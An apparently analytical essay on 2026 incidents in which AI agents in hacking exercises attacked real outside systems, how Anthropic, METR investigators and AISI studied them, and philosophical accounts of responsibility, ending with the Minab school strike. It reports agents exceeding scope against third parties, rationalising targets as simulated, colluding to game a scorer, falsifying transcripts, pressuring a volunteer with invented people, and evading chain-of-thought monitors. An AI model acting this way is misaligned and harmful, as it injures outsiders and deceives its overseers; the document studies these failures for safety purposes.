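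Anthropic now blamed two tendencies. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, or a willingness to keep going with a task even when it could do harm. Anthropic considered Mythos 5's behaviour the most worrying and tested it in several ways.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system. It showed separate copies of the model each tool result the agent had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly called the evidence real in only three of its actions (about 1%). In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

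This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because only the copies had to give an answer. But even among the actions in which the agent took a position, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time. Unlike the copies, the agent had also been told that there was no internet access, which gave it a fair reason to expect a simulation. That could excuse dismissing a few early signs, but hardly almost all of them over many hours.

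Anthropic then asked the model, at many points in the transcript, whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after deciding to publish the package, the model said they might in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around the 1,400th action. The model grew more certain that it was in a simulation while it was collecting evidence that it was not, which suggests that this wasn't an honest change of mind.

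The model's answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Normally, the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases, but this rose to 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators supposedly would not see. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked it why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took back the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

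The most informative experiment used resampling. Just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added technical details that made the system look either more real or more artificial.

| Evidence added to the transcript | Runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real | Runs in which it acted outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Signs of a real system | About 88% | About 45% |
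| Signs of a simulation | Almost none | About 45% |

If the model attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have made attacks less common. The evidence greatly changed what the model wrote but did not clearly change how often it attacked. The result was similar at an earlier point in the transcript, where the model acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of runs regardless of the evidence.

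Mythos 5 did act differently when told plainly that the system was real, however. When Anthropic added a line stating that it was a live host on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. It apparently continued unless it was certain that the system was real. A person who fires a gun at a building that is probably empty is similarly reckless, even if she would not have fired had she seen someone at the window.

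The model also seemed to continue partly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. It never stopped without a reminder.

The model's activations gave weaker evidence. The agent explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these Anthropic's tool translated the activations into text suggesting that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive.

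These results make a simple mistake unlikely, but it is less clear what Mythos 5 knew. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but some of its answers contradicted each other, so they cannot all have been honest reports of one belief. Anthropic has published the transcript, so outsiders can check its interpretation.

### Similar attacks with different causes

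The other incidents looked much like the Mythos 5 case from the victims' side, but the experiments pointed to different causes.

In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack a fictional company, but it found a real one with almost the same name, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Unlike Mythos 5, it recognised that the company was real, and it said so in 89% of its answers to Anthropic's questions. But in 75% of its answers it also said that it had permission, apparently because it could reach the company's website from the exercise. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model always admitted that nobody had.

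The model continued to interact with the company's site in 67% of runs when a registration record showed that the company had existed for years, compared with 69% without the record. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had failed to check its authority, so a clearer statement of which systems were off limits might well have prevented the attack.

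An exercise automatically shut down an internal research model's practice target after 24 hours. The model then tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It broke into neighbouring systems belonging to strangers, but stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. A single transcript can therefore mislead readers about a model's restraint as well as its misconduct. In another experiment, Anthropic gave the model a command for abandoning the task without penalty if the environment had failed. With that command available, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. The lack of such an option was probably part of the reason it had kept going before.

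An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but another configuration mistake prevented this. It tried to stop seven more times before the session ended, and attacked a third party in the meantime. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause in training for its models' biased reasoning. Examples appeared in training transcripts but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training did not directly reward the habit. Adding more exercises designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

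Nobody noticed the problem before release because Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The incidents required both the open connection and the models' tendencies, so an investigator who reported only one would have given an incomplete explanation.

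Anthropic's experience also shows that AI systems can be unreliable investigators. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, relied on an AI agent and missed a set of runs that had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models and was preparing its own investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other incident as serious.

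The company later tested AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An AI investigator that relies on the same text could make the same error.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

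In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software. The agents should have been unable to communicate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to post messages to one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated why they did this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

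ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents cannot break into 30% to 40% of its targets by using the specified flaw. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But the instructions warned that other methods would not count, and a paper the agents had read led them to expect the scorer to check their transcripts, so they set out to fool the scorer.

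Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to find solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence for this motive came largely from what the agents had written. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, and it could assign more than one motive to each agent.

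| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared computers or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The system classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of these agents, and solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they noted that an agent might want transcripts because they could reveal how the scorer worked. The figures are strong evidence that the agents wanted to cheat on the test, but weaker evidence about which form of cheating mattered most.

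Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help others. Individual self-interest therefore does not explain everything the agents did. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain the experiments, but the question was outside the investigation's scope.

The agents also gave little sign of believing the attack was permitted. They often wrote that it was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds. One refused to take part. Another that continued explained its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it." None tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found at most six that considered it. Their conduct fits the definition of misalignment better than Mythos 5's does, because they acknowledged in writing that they were exceeding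 their instructions.

### What six days on site allowed

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but went three times, for a total of six days. Their conclusions changed as they received more evidence.

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200. On their second visit, they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that had written them and realised that most of the relevant agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, it provided a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

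This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and found a likely author for six more. They concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

The investigators did not discover until their third visit that the agents had falsified some of the transcripts. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, the record of at least one action did not match what the agent had done. An earlier search for deception had missed this. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, readers would have had no warning that some of the evidence was false.

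The falsification that the investigators found does little to undermine the main conclusions, because it consisted of small, obvious tests and the agents wrote about fooling the scorer, not people. But investigators are less likely to find a change that an agent conceals well, so 7% is a minimum. The investigators thought large-scale deception was unlikely because they would have expected to see some attempts of intermediate skill, and they saw none.

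They also could not rerun the main model, an internal research system that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of experiment that had changed Anthropic's mind. For example, nobody could test whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known the scorer would not read their transcripts.

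The conclusions about motive therefore rest on the same sort of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. They are nevertheless more secure than Anthropic's first reading, because the OpenAI agents wrote things that counted against them, whereas Mythos 5's talk of a simulation gave it an excuse. The motives the agents wrote down also fit the messages that hundreds of agents exchanged and the work they then did.

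### Using AI to investigate AI

A person could not have read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text that a model processes), and the message board contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 of computing credit.

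These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's account did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst who reviewed the case suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents had approved the plan.

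A more basic problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol was itself under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts were lying, but they could not rule it out and doubted that they would have noticed. Their spot checks gave some protection. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have given more, because two unrelated models are less likely to share the same biases.

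Readers can rely on the exact quotations and on simple counts that people could check, such as the number of messages. Broader judgements, such as how often agents tried to deceive humans, are less reliable because they depend on an AI system having recognised the behaviour in very long and confusing transcripts.

### Was the OpenAI investigation independent?

OpenAI had considerable control over the investigation, although its title describes it as independent. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from what they published. It redacted details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited the published version to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100.

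The agreement restricted the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

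METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They volunteered that this had influenced their judgement while they were drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted the computing credit. The investigators state at the start of their report that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, apart from what the text identifies. They also argue that OpenAI set a strong precedent by answering their questions openly, providing more data when they asked, and bringing them in while its own inquiry was still under way.

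This is a good defence of what they published, much of which embarrasses OpenAI. The investigators also deserve credit for telling readers about the pressure on them. But their candour does not make up for the questions they could not ask. By contrast, a manufacturer that helps the NTSB investigate a crash cannot decide which causes the Board may consider. OpenAI also published its own account on the same day, which the investigators had not seen beforehand and were not allowed to check.

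METR's agreement with Anthropic appears to be broader. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. It is unclear whether METR had published its findings by early December 2026. Until the findings are public, Anthropic's own explanation of its incidents is the fullest one available to outsiders.

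### A government institute investigates its own test

AISI's incident differed from the others because the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that this had been standard practice because the institute wanted to know what a capable attacker could do with each model. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within about an hour and began to review them.

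AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, it found 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

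AISI identified several contributing causes, some of them its own. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed a well-trained model would not need the instruction. It had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits. This mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still behaved the same way.

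In August the institute could not say when the agent had understood that its actions were real, so it built simulated copies of the exercise and published the results on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* reports that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigation found similar but less prominent results in other companies' models.

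The targets in these copies really were simulated, so the model could reach the right answer for bad reasons, and AISI had to assess the reasons. AISI (2026) also told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and reports that this did not make attacks less frequent. Anthropic, however, had found that a plain statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan in the earlier incident. Both results may be right, since the scenarios and wording were different, but an operator cannot safely assume that telling a model the truth will be enough.

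Anthropic examined the same incident separately. Its first response, quoted in August in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), stressed the need for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic's October report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), was much more critical of the model. It confirmed that Mythos 5 had acted outside the exercise in nine of its 43 runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

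Both investigators had a stake in the findings. AISI had designed the test and allowed the internet access, so blaming the model would have been convenient. Anthropic had built the model, so it had reason to blame the test. Yet AISI admitted that its controls were weak, and Anthropic admitted to serious misconduct by its model. Because each made an admission against its own interest, their combined account is more credible than either investigation would be alone.

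XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both investigations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested. AISI observed that newer Claude models attacked less often and mentioned more often that they were being tested.

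Anthropic had run into the same problem in September. In a simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. Their lower rate is encouraging, but a simulation cannot show how they would behave if they thought the consequences were real. Comparing only the runs where a model does not mention a test would help a little, though a model may suspect one without mentioning it.

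AISI has also checked for similar behaviour it may have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It planned to have METR review the incident too, but in August the two had not yet agreed on the review's scope.

The table compares the investigations that have published findings. The last column gives an assessment of how well the evidence supports each finding.

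| Investigator | Access | Editorial control | Main finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on its own incidents | Transcripts, most of the models, their internal activity and training data | Anthropic | Biased reasoning and recklessness, made dangerous by an open internet connection; no single root cause in training | High that more evidence of reality did not stop Mythos 5; low on what it believed |
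| METR and Redwood Research staff, on OpenAI's agents | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews; no access to the main model | The investigators wrote the report; OpenAI could redact non-public information | Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, and knew it was outside their task | High that they meant to cheat; moderate on the exact motive |
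| AISI, on its own test | Its own records and simulated copies of the exercise | AISI | Weak controls, and a model that attacked on invalid grounds | High on the controls; moderate on the model's reasons |
| Anthropic, on AISI's test | Transcripts of the runs and its own model | Anthropic | Actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with severe dishonesty | High on the conduct; moderate on the reasons for it |

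## How does explaining harm bear on who is responsible for it?

Anthropic's investigation explained much of how Claude Mythos 5 came to attack outside computers. It did not settle whether Anthropic, the firm that built the exercise or anyone else should be held responsible for the attack. That depends on what duty each of them had to the owners of those computers, and on whether they had a good defence for any failure to meet that duty.

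### Justifications and excuses

In *A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1961), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguishes two kinds of defence. Someone who offers a justification admits the act but denies that it was wrong. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but accepts only partial responsibility for it, or none.

Suppose the duty manager at the delivery company halts all its robots, and one stops across a fire exit, where a man trips over it. If she halted them because a fault was making them run into people, she has a justification. If there was no fault but a colleague had told her there was, she has an excuse. An engineer would give the same explanation in both cases, that the robot stopped because it was commanded to.

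Excuses vary in kind and strength. Austin imagined a man who sets out to shoot his own donkey and kills his neighbour's. He did it by mistake if he took the neighbour's donkey for his own, and by accident if the animals moved as he fired. Austin also said that a person can plead inadvertence for treading on a snail, but not for treading on a baby. People expect more care when the possible harm is greater. Similarly, "The software took her for a pedestrian" is a fair excuse from a company that tested its robots thoroughly in the rain, but a poor one from a company that ignored its own tester.

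In *Excuses, Excuses*, Baron contrasts justifications and excuses with diplomatic immunity, which protects a person without clearing her of blame. Similarly, a company that settles a lawsuit ends the case without showing that it had a justification or an excuse.

### Resentment and management

In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", another British philosopher, P. F. Strawson, described two ways of regarding a person who has done harm. He observed that people ordinarily respond to one another with resentment, gratitude or indignation, depending on the good or ill will they see in what others do. Sometimes they instead take what he called the objective attitude, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe as seeing people as "needing to be treated or managed".

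Some reasons for dropping resentment concern only the act. If a woman did not know about a danger, or someone pushed her, others stop resenting the injury she caused but still treat her as a responsible person. Other reasons concern the person's condition. A guide from The Open University separates people who are temporarily not fully responsible from people who are not fully responsible because of who they are, such as children. Strawson thought the objective attitude was appropriate for the second group.

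Explaining what caused an act does not by itself excuse it. If having causes were an excuse, and every act has causes, nobody would ever be responsible for anything. Strawson argued that even if causes fully determined human behaviour, it would not follow that everyone always acts by accident or in ignorance. An explanation therefore helps a defendant only if it reveals a specific fact that excuses her, such as that she could not have known about the danger.

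In a no-blame investigation, the investigators take something close to the objective attitude towards everyone involved, including executives, because their only aim is to prevent a recurrence. A court can still hold those people responsible, because the investigators have not found that anyone was unable to act better.

### When either fault would have caused the crash

The courts' but-for test gives a strange answer when two faults would each have been enough to cause the harm.

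Suppose a driverless shuttle approaches a car park wall at 10 metres a second. It needs 10 metres to stop, and its designers added a 5-metre margin, so it should start braking 15 metres from the wall. But its map places the wall 6 metres too far away, and a faulty controller delays the brakes by 0.6 seconds, in which the shuttle travels another 6 metres.

| Map | Brakes | Distance from the wall when braking starts | Result |
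|---|---|---|---|
| Right | On time | 15 metres | Stops with 5 metres to spare |
| Wrong | On time | 9 metres | Crashes |
| Right | Late | 9 metres | Crashes |
| Wrong | Late | 3 metres | Crashes |

The shuttle had a wrong map and slow brakes, and either fault alone would have caused the crash. Neither is a but-for cause, because the crash would still have happened without it. An investigator who relied only on the but-for test would therefore have to clear both the mapping company and the brake maker. Courts have supplementary tests for such cases.

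In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation (what caused a particular event) that avoids this result. Roughly, a factor is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it if some other facts had been different. To test whether the wrong map was a cause, an investigator supposes that the brakes had worked on time. The shuttle would then have crashed with the wrong map and stopped with the right one, so the wrong map was a cause. By the same reasoning, the late braking was also a cause.

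The definition has to limit these hypothetical changes, or too many things would count as causes. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If Suzy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would depend on Billy's throw, so his throw looks like a cause. To rule this out, the definition also requires Billy's throw to break the bottle when the steps between his throw and the breakage stay as they actually were. His rock never hit the bottle, so his throw fails this test, and only Suzy's counts as a cause.

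Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor in question. Anything that was not a cause scores 0. In the shuttle case, the crash would have depended on the wrong map if the shuttle had braked in time, so k is 1 and the map scores 1/2. The late braking also scores 1/2. If worn tyres would also have been enough to cause the crash, each of the three faults would score 1/3.

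The outcome depends on a but-for cause without anything else having to change, so k is 0 and the cause scores 1. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six winning votes scores 1. When the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each vote scores 1/6.

### Why the score does not measure blame

The two scores in the shuttle case add up to 1, but the six scores in the 6–5 vote add up to 6, so the scores are not shares of the responsibility. In a simple fault tree of the Tempe crash, the software's failure, the operator's inattention and the decision to switch off Volvo's automatic braking were all necessary. Each would score 1, so the scores would not help anyone choose among them.

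The score also depends on how the investigator describes the outcome. The shuttle hit the wall at about 30 kilometres per hour with both faults, and would have hit it at about 11 with only one. If a passenger broke her wrist but would have been unhurt at the lower speed, correcting either fault would have prevented the injury. Each fault therefore scores 1 for the injury but only 1/2 for the crash. The investigator's choice of model also affects the score. In Chockler and Halpern's more detailed model of the rock-throwing, Suzy scores 1 if the analyst can suppose that Billy missed, but 1/2 if the model is built so that he never misses.

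More importantly, the score ignores what people knew. Suppose the mapping company surveyed the car park carefully, but the owner moved the wall that night without telling anyone. Even if the brake maker had seen the delay in its own tests and shipped the controller anyway, both faults would still score 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define degree of blame separately. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

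| Situation the brake maker considered possible | Probability | Degree of responsibility for a crash | Contribution to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes work on time | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| The brakes are late and the map is right | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| The brakes are late and the map is wrong | 10% | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.35 |

The mapping company had no reason to suspect a problem, so its degree of blame would be close to 0.

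A person's degree of blame is not a moral verdict, because the definition deliberately leaves out their intentions and the alternatives open to them. Someone must also decide whether to calculate it from what the person believed or from what they should have believed. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing about a well-documented side effect, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed but high given what he should have known. This choice is especially important for companies, because if only actual beliefs counted, a developer could reduce its blame by not testing its product.

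### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. Neither the makers nor the operators of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do after it has learned from experience. No one will therefore be responsible for some harms, even though everyone involved was careful. Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to face the gap.

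Critics who deny the gap reply that he sets the standard too high. A dog owner is responsible for letting her dog run loose in a playground even if she cannot foresee which child it will bite. Likewise, a developer cannot predict every output of a model, but can foresee that some will be harmful, and can test the model, restrict its use or keep it off the market. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that most machines act under people's supervision and in pursuit of people's goals, so the humans in charge resemble managers who answer for their subordinates' work.

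Others accept the gap and try to fill it. Strict liability can make a company compensate a victim even if the company took every reasonable precaution. For military robots, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior person agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. Both ensure that someone answers for the harm, but neither shows that this person did anything wrong. John Danaher wrote in 2016 of a "retribution gap", which would remain because victims often want a wrongdoer punished, and a company that merely pays for bad luck is not a wrongdoer.

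Investigators can help determine whether a particular harm falls into the responsibility gap, because they can find out what people foresaw and could have prevented. In Tempe, Uber could have kept a second operator in the car. Anthropic could have run its exercises without an internet connection, and the invented delivery company could have acted on its tester's report. None of these organisations could have predicted exactly what its system would do, but each could have taken an ordinary precaution. The gap is more plausible when a well-tested system fails in a new way, and investigators would need good test records to recognise such a case.

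### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the technology and its makers. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control-room light went out when the system signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by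 hand at high altitude, lost control.

The operator is often the last safeguard, so she could usually have prevented the harm. Her lapse also stands out more than a design that works the same way every day. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that takes account of people's tendency to single out abnormal events as causes.

In an experiment published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine share control of a car. Participants read about cases in which such a car had killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The cases were imaginary, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to jurors who hear weeks of evidence.

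An operator who takes most of the blame may still deserve some of it. How much she deserves depends on what she could have done with the information, time and training she had. Uber's operator could have put her phone away, whereas the pilots of Flight 447 could not have kept their sensors from freezing. Critics of the Uber case object that prosecutors charged nobody but the operator.

### The school in Minab

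On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

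The building had once been part of a military base. According to The New York Times (2026), it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target in the data it sent to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. Maven also used Anthropic's model Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Claude scanned and summarised documents. The Decoder reports a larger role, in which Claude suggested roughly 1,000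 targets on the first day.

Accounts of the cause have changed as officials have talked to journalists. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists and study satellite photographs. They thought the base had probably been on a list the military had built up over decades, and suggested that AI might have caught the mistake. According to The Decoder, an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting system. According to KEYT, CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency". The warnings were built into the platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who also blamed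 overreliance on Palantir's AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes.

These accounts can be true together. The table gives an assessment of whether each reported factor was a but-for cause.

| Reported factor | Would the strike have gone ahead without it? |
|---|---|
| The target data labelled the school as military | Probably not, since the military removes known schools from its lists |
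| The analyst's note did not reach the targeting system | Probably not, if someone had acted on it |
| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Probably not, if a fresh check had used recent images |
| Maven recommended the site | Unclear, since the site was probably on a target list already |

The case against the software therefore depends partly on how it affected the people using it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, so each decision could take longer than that, but the pace may have discouraged checks that planners would otherwise have made. The Pentagon's records could show how long reviewers spent on this target and whether they relied on Maven's recommendation instead of checking.

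Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be right if "at fault" means malfunctioning, because software that ranks targets using a wrong label can be working as designed. Palantir's statement leaves open whether Maven should have let users approve a target before anyone rechecked old intelligence.

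Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude had played. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Amodei considered the use consistent with Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision in this case. But formal authority shows little about a person's responsibility unless they had the time and information to say no. If a junior reviewer approved the target based on a wrong label and a confident recommendation, blaming her would make her a moral crumple zone that protects senior commanders. Blaming the AI could also protect them.

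The belief that the school was a military building would be an excuse for the strike, not a justification. Austin called this kind of excuse a mistake. Its strength depends on how carefully the planners checked, and international law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If commanders ignored repeated warnings that their intelligence was old, the excuse is weak. There would also be no responsibility gap, because the danger was foreseeable and people had the power to prevent it.

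Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame another department or a contractor. As of early July, the administration had not directly accepted blame (Associated Press, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The Pentagon still had not released them by 26 November (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

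### Does an explanation soften judgement?

People sometimes become more lenient when they hear a causal explanation for bad behavior, even though philosophers may agree that such an explanation is not an excuse. John Monterosso, Edward Royzman and Barry Schwartz tested this in *Explaining Away Responsibility* (2005). They gave students and suburban residents short stories about people who had behaved badly, and varied whether the stated cause was physical, such as a chemical imbalance, or an experience, such as abusive parents. They also varied how consistently people with that background behaved the same way.

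When the cause of a behaviour was physical, participants excused people more and were more likely to call the behaviour "automatic". The consistency of the behaviour had a smaller effect, although it is arguably better evidence of whether a person could have acted otherwise. Abuse can affect a person as powerfully as brain chemistry, so participants seem to have responded partly to the type of explanation. The study used questionnaires about imaginary people, so nobody's punishment depended on the answers.

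Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery (2012) ran a similar experiment with 181 American state trial judges. Each judge read about a man convicted of a violent assault whom experts had diagnosed as a psychopath. Judges who also read expert testimony about a biological cause of his condition gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 years from the others, a difference of 1.1 years, or about 8%. They were also more likely to list mitigating factors (47.8% compared with 29.7%). These results come from a single imaginary case.

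In a 2015 experiment by Johannes Fuss and colleagues, 372 German judges considered a similar case. The biological explanation lowered their estimate of the man's legal responsibility but did not shorten his sentence, and it made them more likely to order him confined to a psychiatric hospital. The judges had moved towards what Strawson called the objective attitude without becoming more lenient.

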